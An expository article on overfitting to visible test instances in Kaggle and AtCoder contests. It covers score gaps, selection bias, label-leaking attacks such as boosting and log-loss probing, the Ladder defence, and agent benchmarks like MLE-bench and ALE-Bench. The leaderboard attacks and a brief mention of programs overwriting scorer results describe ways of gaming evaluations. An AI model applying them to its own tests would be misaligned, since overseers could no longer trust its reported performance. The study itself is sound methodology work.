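# Overfitting to Visible Test Instances in Heuristic Contests and Machine-Learning Competitions

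## Provisional and final scores in contests

Many programming and machine-learning contests give each entry a provisional score, which entrants can see while the contest runs, and a final score on separate test items, which the organisers withhold until it closes. In the WattBot 2025 Challenge, sixty-six teams built systems to answer about 300 technical questions from 32 documents on the energy consumption of AI. During the contest, each team could see its score on 66 percent of the questions. The other 34 percent, roughly a hundred questions, determined the final standings. *KohakuRAG* (Yeh, Ku and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the organisers published the final results, the team in fifth place dropped to seventeenth and a team in twenty-first place rose to second. The paper's own system ranked first in both tables.

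An *instance* is one test item, such as a question in WattBot, an image or a table row in most machine-learning competitions, or an input file in a contest for programs. The *visible set* consists of the instances whose scores entrants can see before the contest closes, whether or not they can read the instances themselves. Entrants see scores on the *hidden set* only after the close. An entry's *provisional score* is its score on the visible set, and its *final score* is its score on the hidden set. The *gap* is the provisional score minus the final score, so a positive gap means the provisional score overstated the entry's performance.

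The team that fell to seventeenth had a provisional score of 0.856 and a final score of 0.806. The gap of 0.050 equals about five of the roughly one hundred hidden questions. The winners had a gap almost as large, 0.041, but kept first place because the teams closest behind them lost just as much. They finished 0.003 ahead of the team that had risen from twenty-first. Kaggle entrants call the reordering between the provisional and final rankings a *shake-up*. An entrant's change in rank depends on everyone else's gap as well as their own.

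The second score is meant to guard against *overfitting*. An entrant who repeatedly revises a system, keeping whatever raises the provisional score, may end up with one that suits those instances but does no better on others. The two scores alone are not enough to determine whether this happened to the fifth-placed team in WattBot, because luck can affect scores considerably with only a hundred questions, and the hidden questions may have been harder.

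### How a Kaggle competition works

Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017. A typical competition provides training data with labels, the right answers a model learns from, such as a diagnosis for each scan or a sales figure for each day. It also provides test data without labels. An entrant trains a model on the training data, runs it on the test data and uploads a file with one prediction per row. Kaggle compares the predictions with the labels it has withheld and returns a score.

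Kaggle divides the test rows into a public and a private part, usually at random, or by date when the task is to forecast a time series. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a passage in a handbook for Kaggle entrants, notes that the rows are not labelled as public or private, so entrants must predict all of them without knowing which ones count toward the displayed score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) explains that Kaggle computes both scores for every submission but shows only the public one. It estimates that the two differ by 5 to 10 percent on average, though this estimate has not been peer reviewed. The public score is the provisional score, and the private score is the final one. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same arrangement on another platform, where the organisers of each contest choose the percentage split.

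In some competitions, entrants submit a program, called a notebook, which the platform runs on test data they cannot see. In others, the hidden test data does not yet exist while entrants are submitting. In a competition for the trading firm Optiver, entrants predicted the closing prices of hundreds of Nasdaq stocks, and Bönisch and Losaria describe how the models were scored on market data from the period after submissions closed.

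Kaggle limits how often an entrant can request a score, or *query* the scorer. A common limit is five submissions a day, which would still allow about 450 queries over a three-month competition.

At the end of the contest, each entrant picks two submissions, and the private scores of those submissions decide the ranking. If an entrant makes no choice, the two with the best public scores are used, according to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*. An unselected submission does not count toward the ranking, however well it scores on the hidden set. Entrants who distrust the public score can choose on other grounds, such as results on held-out training data.

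Entrants learn their private scores only after the contest closes. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) gives the full record of one entry to a knee MRI challenge that drew 6,299 teams. The first submission scored 0.735 in public and 0.713 in private, and the one that fixed the entry's final rank scored 0.958 and 0.943. The gap between public and private scores shrank from 0.022 to 0.015 while both scores rose by more than 0.2, and the public score was a good guide to progress throughout. The gap was present on the first submission, before the entrant had received any feedback from the scorer, so the entrant's resubmissions cannot have created it.

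### How an AtCoder Heuristic Contest works

A heuristic contest sets an optimisation problem with no known practical method for finding the best possible answer, and ranks programs by how good their answers are. The Japanese company AtCoder holds its AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHC) 10 to 18 times a year, each with one new problem and around 1,000 participants. These figures come from *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at the AI company Sakana AI wrote with AtCoder staff.

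AHC006 asked for a delivery round. Each input lists 1,000 orders, and every order has a restaurant and a destination on a square map. The program chooses 50 orders and prints a route that starts and ends at an office in the centre and passes each restaurant before the matching destination. It has two seconds of processor time per input; other AHC problems allow up to ten. A route of length $T$ earns

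$$\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{10^8}{1000+T}\right)$$

points, so that a route of 5,000 earns 16,667 and one of 4,000 earns 20,000. The submission's score is the sum over 100 inputs, and a single crash, timeout or illegal route turns the whole total into zero.

Entrants submit source code, which AtCoder runs on 50 to 300 unpublished inputs, depending on the contest. AtCoder posts the total score on a live table. Entrants can see one another's scores there, and some may infer from a sudden jump what kind of method a leader has found.

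The procedure after a contest closes depends on its format. Long contests run for one to two weeks, and short ones for about four hours. In AHC063, a long contest, AtCoder treated the live ranking as provisional. The rules called for a *system test* after the contest to determine the final ranking, using a larger number of inputs, none of which had been used for the provisional ranking. The system test covered only each entrant's last submission that compiled, even if an earlier one was better. AHC066 had the same rules, and both contests required entrants to wait at least 30 minutes between submissions. This limits an entrant to about 480 submissions in a 240-hour contest, a common length for the long format.

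Imajuku and colleagues report that short contests have no second round of scoring, so the live ranking is final. The four-hour AHC006, for example, ranked entrants by their highest score during the contest and broke ties by submission time, and its problem statement ruled out a system test. AtCoder's *Introduction to Heuristics Contest* also counted each entrant's best submission, scored on 50 inputs, and did not retest on others. The rules of AHC057 set a five-minute wait between submissions and mentioned neither a provisional ranking nor a system test. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* was an exception. It lasted ten hours and had the same five-minute wait, but ended with a system test on new inputs.

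The usual short contest therefore has no hidden set in the sense defined above. Entrants see their scores on the inputs throughout the contest, and those scores decide the ranking. Imajuku and colleagues call the inputs hidden because entrants cannot read them. A program that happens to suit the 100 inputs of AHC006 can win within the rules, and no later run tests whether it would do as well on 100 others.

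When a contest has a system test, its totals may need rescaling before they can be compared with provisional scores. In one heuristic contest listed at competitiveprogramming.info, EvbCFfp1XB led fhlasek 99.03 to 98.82 on provisional score but trailed 1,976.98 to 1,977.53 in the final. The final totals are about twenty times larger, presumably because the final run used about twenty times as many inputs. If so, the comparable final scores are 98.85 and 98.88, which means that EvbCFfp1XB's score fell by 0.18 and fhlasek's rose by 0.06, enough to swap first and second place.

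Even this conversion does not work for some AHC problems. In AHC016, for example, each output was scored relative to the best output that any participant produced for the same input, so an entrant's total could drop when a rival improved. Running conditions can also differ between the provisional and system tests. After the system test of AHC003, AtCoder reported that some programs had run slightly slower than in the provisional test and that several had exceeded the time limit. It rejudged those submissions.

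### Reading an instance, seeing its score, drawing a new one

The words "hidden" and "public" blur three kinds of access that an entrant may have.

Entrants can sometimes read the test instances. In an ordinary Kaggle competition, they can download the test rows, complete except for the labels, then study how the rows are distributed or compare them with the training data.

In some contests, entrants can see only a score. AtCoder keeps the inputs behind an AHC's live standings on its servers, so entrants have to guess from the total score which change helped and why. Kaggle competitions that take notebooks work in much the same way.

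Sometimes entrants can also produce as many similar instances as they want with an *instance generator*, a program that makes new inputs by the contest's published procedure. For AHC006, the generator draws the coordinates of a restaurant and a destination at random between 0 and 800, and draws again if the two are less than 100 apart. AtCoder gives entrants such a generator, along with a tool that displays what their program did on an input.

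A generator helps an entrant more than either of the other kinds of access. At two seconds per input, one processor core can run 10,000 inputs in under six hours. An AHC entrant can compare two versions of a program on all of them without using a submission, and learn which is better far more reliably than from the live score on 100 inputs. Kaggle entrants rarely have anything comparable, because their labels come from sources such as radiologists' readings of scans or shops' sales records. The nearest substitute is to set aside part of the training data, which is fixed in size.

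### The contests as AI benchmarks

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 Kaggle competitions, most with a new data split, as an offline test for agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code in a loop. It ranks each agent against the private leaderboard of the human entrants. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku and colleagues) similarly uses 40 AHC problems. It runs each agent's program on the inputs that decided the original contest and ranks it in the original standings.

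Neither benchmark reproduces the live score. In MLE-bench, an agent can check as often as it likes whether a submission has the right format, but the checking tool reports nothing else. In ALE-Bench, an agent can run its programs on a fixed list of 50 inputs or on inputs it generates itself, and for each run it receives the input, the output and the score. Imajuku and colleagues call a run on the fixed list "public evaluation", which could be confused with Kaggle's public leaderboard or AtCoder's live ranking. It corresponds instead to the testing that a human entrant does at home.

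The inputs that determine an agent's rank are used only once, in a "private evaluation" that ends the session. In short contests, human entrants saw live scores on these same inputs. The agent therefore gets one attempt with no prior feedback on them, whereas people could resubmit throughout the contest and keep their best result.

Local runs on ALE-Bench, however, have no waiting time. In four-hour sessions, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs per problem, and ALE-Agent, which Sakana AI built for the benchmark, wrote about 1,000. A five-minute wait between submissions would have allowed 48. ALE-Agent later took first place in a live contest, AHC058, ahead of 804 human participants by Sakana AI's account. More recent experiments run much longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026), which took some of its tasks from ALE-Bench, allowed each agent 100 million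 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, per session on a single task.

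## What makes up the gap between the two scores

Let $S_V$ be a submission's mean score on the $n$ visible instances and $S_H$ its mean score on the $n'$ hidden ones, with higher scores better. Nobody can observe how the submission would do over an unlimited supply of new instances, but that long-run average helps to explain why the two scores differ. Call it $\mu_V$ for instances from the source of the visible set and $\mu_H$ for instances from the source of the hidden set. Then the gap is

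$$S_V-S_H=\underbrace{(S_V-\mu_V)}_{\text{visible excess}}+\underbrace{(\mu_V-\mu_H)}_{\text{distribution shift}}+\underbrace{(\mu_H-S_H)}_{\text{hidden-set noise}}.$$

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used the same identity, written in error rates, to study image classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* The visible excess is how much better a submission did on these visible instances than it would in the long run. Sampling noise, selection bias and adaptive overfitting can all contribute to it. The hidden set adds only sampling noise, provided nobody used its scores to build or choose the submission.

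### Four components

Any finite set of instances is a little easier or harder for a given submission than the whole source it was drawn from. If the author fixed the submission before seeing any score, this *sampling noise* averages zero. Its typical size is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of instances and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the submission's score across instances, so quadrupling $n$ halves the noise.

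Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, used this idea to build a test for Kaggle competitions. They count a submission's mistakes on all the test rows. They then compute how often randomly splitting those rows into public and private parts of the original sizes would make the two accuracies differ by at least the observed amount. The same calculation can be applied to the WattBot team that fell from fifth place to seventeenth with a gap of 0.050. If each of the 300 questions were marked either right or wrong, about a quarter of random splits would produce a gap at least that large in either direction.

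*Selection bias* arises when an entrant scores several candidates on the visible set and keeps the best. Picking the highest score favours candidates that were lucky on that set as well as those that are good. This bias is absent if there is only one candidate, or if the entrant chooses on one set of instances and measures the winner on another.

*Adaptive overfitting* requires feedback from earlier scores. Suppose an AHC entrant tries five values of a parameter, keeps the one with the highest live score and builds the next version on it. If that value won partly because it suited a few of the visible inputs by chance, the next version inherits that advantage, so its expected visible excess is positive before anyone has scored it. Fixing all the candidates before the first score comes back would remove this effect but not selection bias.

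Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured the two effects separately. They tuned machine-learning pipelines on 64 datasets by choosing algorithms and their *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training. They used two search methods: random search, which draws each configuration without regard to earlier results, and Bayesian optimisation, which proposes each new configuration using a statistical model fitted to the earlier scores. Each method proposed 250 configurations per run, with 100 runs per dataset.

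Schröder and colleagues averaged the gap at each step over all configurations proposed at that step, whether or not the search later chose them. A configuration fixed in advance has an expected gap of zero under a random split, so an average that rises with the step number is evidence of feedback. On a census dataset with 500 validation instances, the average stayed near zero for random search and rose to about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy in the last steps of Bayesian optimisation. The configuration that Bayesian optimisation finally chose had an average gap of 2.2 points, because picking the top scorer added selection bias.

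The upward trend was statistically significant on 41 of the 48 classification datasets but on only 3 of the 16 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. On the census data, the final gap for Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times the gap for random search with 100 validation instances and 3.3 times with 5,000. Adding instances reduced the selection bias faster than it reduced the adaptive part. An earlier study by Fabris and Freitas found no significant link between the number of tuning steps and the gap, but it had only one run for each of its 17 datasets.

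*Distribution shift*, a difference in the kinds of instances the two test sets contain, can produce a gap even when nobody has used the visible scores to select or tune a model. Recht and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for almost a decade, and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. The best ImageNet model's accuracy dropped from 83 to 72 percent. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain about one point of the drop. The rest could have come from years of tuning on the old images or from the new images being harder, and we can't distinguish these causes from one model's two scores.

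Recht and colleagues compared many models on the original and new test sets. Later models tended to lose less accuracy on the new sets, although they had been tuned more and should have lost the most if tuning were the cause. Each additional point of accuracy on the original set went with 1.1 additional points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. This comparison would not detect adaptation that affected every model equally. But Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new images, which supports their conclusion that the drop was mainly due to distribution shift.

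An organiser can rule out distribution shift by pooling the test instances and splitting them at random. One part will still be somewhat harder by chance, but that is sampling noise. In an AHC with a system test, drawing both sets of inputs from one instance generator also rules out a shift if the running conditions match. The slower runs in the system test of AHC003 would count as a shift.

### How large selection bias can get

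Suppose an entrant has $m$ equally good candidates, each with the same long-run average $\mu$. On a single instance, a candidate's score varies around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its mean over $n$ independent instances varies with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and, for a few dozen instances or more, usually follows something close to a normal distribution. The entrant keeps the candidate with the highest mean, whose expected score is

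$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le m} S_V(f_j)\right]\approx\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,e_m,$$

where $e_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Because every candidate has the same $\mu$, everything after the plus sign is inflation. On new instances from the same source, the winner's expected score is just $\mu$.

If the standard deviation is 10 percent of the mean score and there are 50 visible instances, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is 1.41 percent of the mean. With 100 candidates, $e_m$ is 2.51, so the winner's score is on average about 3.5 percent too high.

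| Candidates $m$ | $e_m$ | Inflation if scores are independent | Inflation if scores correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 3.04 | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates because $e_m$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds about one percentage point in the independent case. Using 200 instances instead of 50 would halve every percentage in the table.

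The scores of different versions of one program are rarely independent. In the delivery problem of AHC006, an input with many short deliveries near the office raises the score of almost any sensible program. If any two candidates' scores on the same instance have correlation $\rho$, each score's deviation from $\mu$ splits into a part common to all candidates, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and an individual part, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The common part changes every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Only the individual part inflates the winner's score, so the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.9$ this factor is 0.32, which reduces the inflation from 3.5 percent to 1.1 percent.

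The common part still adds sampling noise to the gap. In this example, the standard deviation of that noise is 1.3 percent of the mean score, slightly more than the selection bias from 100 correlated candidates. The noise shifts every entrant's gap in the same direction, so if every entrant's score drops, the only reason may be that the visible instances were easy.

These figures assume that the candidates have equal true quality and equally variable scores, that their scores are related only through the stated correlation, and that the entrant wrote them all before seeing any result. Clearly inferior candidates seldom win, so a list of 1,000 that includes 900 bad ones behaves more like a list of 100.

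Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a guarantee that requires neither equal quality nor independence between candidates. For scores between 0 and 1 and $k$ candidates fixed in advance, the probability that any visible score is more than $\varepsilon$ away from its long-run average is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 10,000 instances and 95 percent confidence, this bound puts a single candidate's score within 1.4 percentage points of its true value, and the scores of 1,000 candidates all within 2.3 points. It grows like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ for $k$ candidates and $n$ instances, much as in the normal calculation. Blum and Hardt point out that the argument fails when an entrant uses earlier scores to construct a later candidate, because that candidate is no longer independent of the visible instances. Deliberate attacks on the scorer exploit this dependence and can produce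 much larger errors.

### When the gap reflects a bad choice

An inflated score can still belong to the best candidate. Suppose the 100 independent candidates do differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 1.41 percent of the mean score, the same as the noise in their visible scores. On average, the top scorer will then appear 5 percent better than the typical candidate, and half of that lead will be luck. An entrant who chooses the top scorer should expect its score to drop by 2.5 percent on the hidden set, but should still expect it to be 2.5 percent better than the typical candidate. No other rule based on these scores alone would do better on average.

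In an example from *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), converted here from error rates to accuracies, one configuration scores 0.70 on the validation data and 0.60 on new data, and the next scores 0.80 and 0.65. The gap widens from 0.10 to 0.15, yet the second configuration is better on both measures. If every candidate had the same gap, the visible ranking would match the true ranking.

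Schneider and colleagues use the name *overtuning* for the case in which the search has replaced a candidate with one that is worse on new data. At each step $t$ of a search, let $f^*_t$ be the leader, the candidate with the best visible score so far. Written in scores, overtuning at step $t$ is

$$\max_{s\le t}\mu(f^*_s)-\mu(f^*_t),$$

the true quality of the best leader up to that point minus the true quality of the current one. It is zero if the current leader is at least as good as every earlier leader. *Relative overtuning* divides this loss by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first candidate. If the first candidate has a true accuracy of 70 percent, a later leader reaches 80 and the final one has 78, overtuning is 2 points and relative overtuning is 0.2. At a value of 1, the search has lost everything it gained.

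Schneider and colleagues measured how common overtuning is by reanalysing tuning runs from seven published collections, mostly random searches. About 60 percent of the runs had no overtuning, and 70 percent had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10 percent it exceeded 1, meaning that the chosen configuration did worse on new data than the first one tried or the default. The share of runs with overtuning ranged from almost none in one collection to more than half in two others.

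These percentages leave out the roughly 38.5 percent of runs in which tuning never improved on the starting point by more than 0.001, because dividing by so small a gain makes the ratio meaningless. Schneider and colleagues also had to estimate true quality from finite test sets, so the "best earlier leader" was partly lucky. This creates a bias in the other direction, probably making overtuning look somewhat more frequent than it is.

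In 14,400 random searches of 500 evaluations each, the odds of overtuning rose as a search went on and then levelled off. The odds with 5,000 observations in the dataset were roughly half those with 500, other things being equal. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many different splits of the data into training and validation parts, also lowered the odds.

A method can produce a larger gap between the two scores and still perform better on new data. Schröder and colleagues found this when they compared Bayesian optimisation with random search. Schneider and colleagues found that Bayesian optimisation made overtuning slightly more likely but reduced its size by about a quarter in the runs where it occurred.

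Cawley and Talbot (2010) had described the same phenomenon fifteen years earlier in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, but gave no formal measure of it. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 instances and tuned a classifier on each by minimising its cross-validation error. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the tuning began to fit random peculiarities of the sample.

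Cawley and Talbot traced the problem to the variance of the score used for tuning. The best candidate still scores highest if every score is off by the same amount, but may not if the scores are noisy, even when they are right on average. They also found the effect on real data when they compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version that had a separate setting for each input feature. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training cases, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but misclassified 22.8 percent of new cases, against 16.7 percent for the simple one. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so better tuning could have made it as accurate.

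### Four cases

When an entrant makes a single submission and its score drops, as with the first submission to the knee MRI challenge, the drop can only come from sampling noise and distribution shift, unless an observer picked out that submission because it led the provisional table. In that case, selection bias also contributes. If 66 teams submit once each, the leader's score is the best of 66, so it has selection bias even though the team had only one candidate.

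The ranking of closely matched entrants can change completely without any overfitting. If 100 entrants are equally good and submit once each, the provisional winner is as likely to finish last as first. The average gap over all entrants is therefore more informative than changes in rank. Each entrant's individual luck nearly cancels out in that average, while widespread adaptation to the visible instances raises it. An easy visible set also raises it, so the average alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

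In a time-series contest, the hidden instances may come from a later period than the visible ones. A model of shop sales that is tested on spring data and ranked on December data can lose accuracy even on its first submission. This gap comes from distribution shift, so limiting the number of submissions would not reduce it. The hidden score can also be noisy even with thousands of rows, because all the sales in one December share the same weather and the same economy. If the contest is meant to measure accuracy on Decembers in general, it has a sample of only one.

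When an entrant has tuned a candidate on 500 successive scores, all four components may be present. The entrant can separate some of them by scoring the finished candidate on many new instances from the visible source, which removes distribution shift from the comparison and leaves the visible excess. With the standard deviation and the 50 instances assumed above, choosing among 500 equally good candidates fixed in advance would inflate the score by 4.3 percent, or by 1.4 percent at a correlation of 0.9. An excess well above that, after allowing for sampling noise, would suggest adaptive overfitting. To find out whether the tuning did any harm, the entrant would also have to score the earlier leaders on the new instances and check whether any of them beats the final choice.

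Two other problems can inflate scores but are not overfitting in this sense. A model trained on the test answers may score well on both the visible and the hidden set, so its gap can be zero while both scores overstate its ability. A program that tampers with the scorer, for example by overwriting the recorded result, gets a higher score without doing better on any instance.

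## How repeated scoring leaks a hidden test set

Entrants in a Kaggle competition cannot see the labels of the visible rows, but every score they receive depends on those labels. Suppose a two-class task is scored by accuracy on 4,000 visible rows. If an entrant changes one row's prediction and resubmits, the accuracy moves up or down by 0.025 percentage points, and the direction reveals that row's label. Four thousand such submissions would recover every label. An entrant who changes many predictions at once learns a little about all of those rows, but less about any single one.

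When 701 candidates are fixed in advance and scored on 4,000 rows, every visible accuracy is within 3.6 percentage points of its long-run average, at 95 percent confidence. The leak breaks this guarantee. A fixed candidate's lucky and unlucky rows nearly cancel, but an entrant can learn from earlier scores which candidates were lucky overall and combine them, so that their luck adds up.

### The boosting attack

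Blum and Hardt turned this observation into an attack that needs no model and no look at the data. They discard every guess that scores below chance. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, gets more out of the same number of submissions by inverting those guesses instead:

1. Submit $k$ lists of labels, each filled in by coin flips, and note the accuracy of each.
2. Keep every list that scored above 50 percent. In the others, change every 0 to a 1 and every 1 to a 0, which turns an accuracy of 49 percent into 51.
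3. For each row, take the majority vote of the $k$ lists, and submit the result.

With 4,000 visible rows, the accuracy of a random list has a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. Inverting the lists that score below 50 percent raises the average accuracy to 50.63 percent, which is also the probability that a list is right about any given visible row. Out of 700 lists, an average of 354.4 therefore vote for the correct label, 4.4 more than half. The standard deviation of that count is 13.2, so the majority is correct unless the count falls more than a third of a standard deviation below its average. The majority is therefore correct on about 63 percent of the visible rows.

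The vote is right half the time on new rows, because none of the 700 scores depended on those rows' labels. Its visible score is 13 points higher, although the entrant has learned nothing about the task. If the entrant had discarded the below-chance lists, as in the original attack, about 350 votes would remain and the visible score would be about 59 percent.

Only the last of the 701 submissions uses any feedback. The entrant could have written the first 700 before the contest opened, and the best of them would score about 52.5 percent through selection bias alone. The other ten points or so come from combining the 700 in the last submission.

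In general, the expected visible accuracy of the vote is close to

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)\approx\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and the approximation on the right holds while $k$ is well below $n$. Four times as many submissions double the gain, and four times as many rows halve it. For 1,000 submissions on 1,000 rows the formula gives 79 percent, and Zheng's simulation of that case reached about 80. Selection among fixed candidates inflates a score much more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$.

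Blum and Hardt simulated their version of the attack on 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted toward the visible score. The attacker does not need to know which rows those are. The visible score of the final vote was strongly inflated, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 rows stayed close to one half. Kaggle rounded scores to about five decimal places at the time, but this does not prevent the attack, which tolerates errors of up to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each reported score, or 1.6 percentage points for $n = 4{,}000$. A daily limit is a greater obstacle, since 700 submissions at five a day would take 140 days.

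### When the score is more detailed than accuracy

Many competitions ask for probabilities and score them by *log-loss*, which is the average over all rows of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. By choosing the probabilities, an entrant controls how much each possible label would add to the score. If they are chosen so that different combinations of labels produce different scores, the entrant can then work out the labels of several rows with certainty from one precisely reported score.

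*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes an attack on a live competition to classify cervical scans into three categories. In the first stage, Kaggle reported the log-loss on all 512 test images up to five times a day. Whitehill used these scores to recover all 512 labels in 98 rounds, without training a classifier, and reached a log-loss of 0.00000. Several other entrants had the same perfect score, not necessarily by the same method, and he ranked fourth of 848.

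Labels for 512 images in three categories contain at most 812 bits of information, so each of the 98 scores revealed about eight bits. A limit of five queries a day offers little protection, since 98 queries take less than three weeks.

In the second stage the organisers added new images, and the original 512 made up a quarter of the enlarged test set. The displayed ranking still used only those 512, so Whitehill stayed at the top for about two weeks. The final ranking used the whole set. For the new images he had submitted equal probabilities for the three classes, and he fell to 225th. That is still a high place for an entry made without a model, presumably because the final score also counted the images he had already solved. Whitehill concludes that organisers should rank entrants only on rows that have never counted towards a reported score.

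### Counting what the entrant could have been told

A guarantee for adaptive entrants is still possible if the scorer can give only a limited number of different answers. An entrant's *feedback history* is the full sequence of answers they receive. Once the entrant has fixed a method, including any random choices, the history determines the final submission. If there are $M$ possible histories, there are at most $M$ possible final submissions, and someone could in principle list them all before the scorer uses any labels.

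Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this argument to extend guarantees for fixed candidates to adaptive ones. If each of the $M$ submissions has at most a probability $\beta$ of a misleading visible score, the one that the entrant ends up with has at most a probability $M\beta$. By the guarantee for fixed candidates, $\beta$ is $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$ for an error larger than $\varepsilon$ on $n$ rows. Setting $2Me^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$ equal to $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-d$, the error of the final submission's visible score is at most

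$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/d)}{2n}}.$$

If the scorer returns yes or no to each of 50 queries on 5,000 rows, and both answers are possible every time, then $M=2^{50}$ and, with $d=0.05$, the bound is 6.2 percentage points. The bound is 1.9 points for a single submission fixed in advance, and the joint bound for 50 such submissions is 2.8. If the scorer returns the exact accuracy each time, every answer has 5,001 possible values and the bound for 50 queries rises to 21 points.

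The boosting attack also uses one bit per query, since the final vote depends only on whether each score was above or below 50 percent. For 700 such bits on 4,000 rows, the bound is 25 points, about twice the roughly 13 points that the attack achieves. No valid bound for this case could be lower than what the attack achieves.

The number of possible histories falls sharply if most of the answers have to be the same. If the scorer on 5,000 rows answers up to 700 yes-or-no queries but shuts down after the fifth yes, there are about 1.4 trillion possible histories. That is far fewer than the $2^{50}$ that 50 unrestricted answers allow, and the bound is 5.6 points. Dwork and colleagues used this principle to build a validation procedure in which an analyst can ask a great many questions as long as few of the answers are yes.

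### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt apply the same principle to a contest ranking. Their mechanism, the *Ladder*, displays one score for each entrant and changes it only when a new submission beats it by more than a set margin $\eta$. The display then shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. With a margin of 0.01 and a displayed score of 0.80, a submission that scores 0.806 leaves the display at 0.80, and one that scores 0.813 changes it to 0.81. When the display doesn't change, the entrant learns only that the submission didn't beat the displayed score by more than the margin. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the display can rise only about $1/\eta$ times, however many submissions the entrant makes.

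This design gives up on accurate feedback for every submission. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient scorer can keep all its answers accurate for more than about $n^2$ adaptively chosen queries. The Ladder only has to keep the displayed score $R_t$ after $t$ submissions close to the true quality $\mu$ of the best one so far. Written in scores, the theorem is

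$$\Pr\left\{\left|\max_{i\le t}\mu(f_i)-R_t\right|>\varepsilon+\eta\right\}\le\exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon^2n+\left(\frac1\eta+2\right)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta}+1\right).$$

With a well-chosen margin, the error over $k$ submissions is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can do better than order $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$, even when the entrant fixes every submission in advance.

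For contests of ordinary size, the guarantee is weak in absolute terms. With 4,000 rows, 700 submissions and 95 percent confidence, it allows an error of about 25 points even with the best choice of margin. But the allowed error grows slowly with the number of submissions, reaching only 28 points at 70,000. By contrast, a boosting attack with that many submissions would get almost every visible row right against a scorer that reports everything.

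Blum and Hardt ran their experiments with a version that sets its own margin. It requires a new submission to beat the previous best by more than one estimated standard error of the difference between them. Under the boosting attack, this version's displayed score was off by no more than one would expect for the best of $k$ random guesses.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction competition. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, with a few swaps in the top ten that were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does not distort the ranking in such a contest, but it doesn't test whether the Ladder would correct the ranking in a badly overfitted one.

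Zheng found two ways around the Ladder. The self-adjusting margin shrinks when two submissions are nearly identical, so an attacker can climb by changing two predictions at a time. A fixed margin prevents this. The Ladder also limits feedback per account, so an entrant who opened a new account for every submission would get every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng's version of the guarantee requires a number of rows proportional to the number of accounts and to $1/\eta^3$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, for one account that is about 1,000 rows for a precision of 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

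### Small test sets and added noise

Medical contests often have only a few hundred patients in total. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) showed that the Ladder can fail badly at that size. In the paper's attack, the entrant submits one simple model per input feature and notes which submission last raised the displayed score. The feature in that model must be associated with the visible answers, if only by chance. The entrant keeps that feature, tries adding each of the remaining ones, and repeats the procedure.

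They ran ten rounds of the attack on 120 simulated cases, split into three roughly equal parts for training, visible scoring and final scoring. The 1,000 features had no real connection to the answers. The mean squared error on the visible part fell to about 0.4, on a scale where always predicting the average gives 1. The expected error on the final part remained close to 1. The attack takes nearly 10,000 submissions against about 40 visible cases, so it depends on organisers not limiting submissions.

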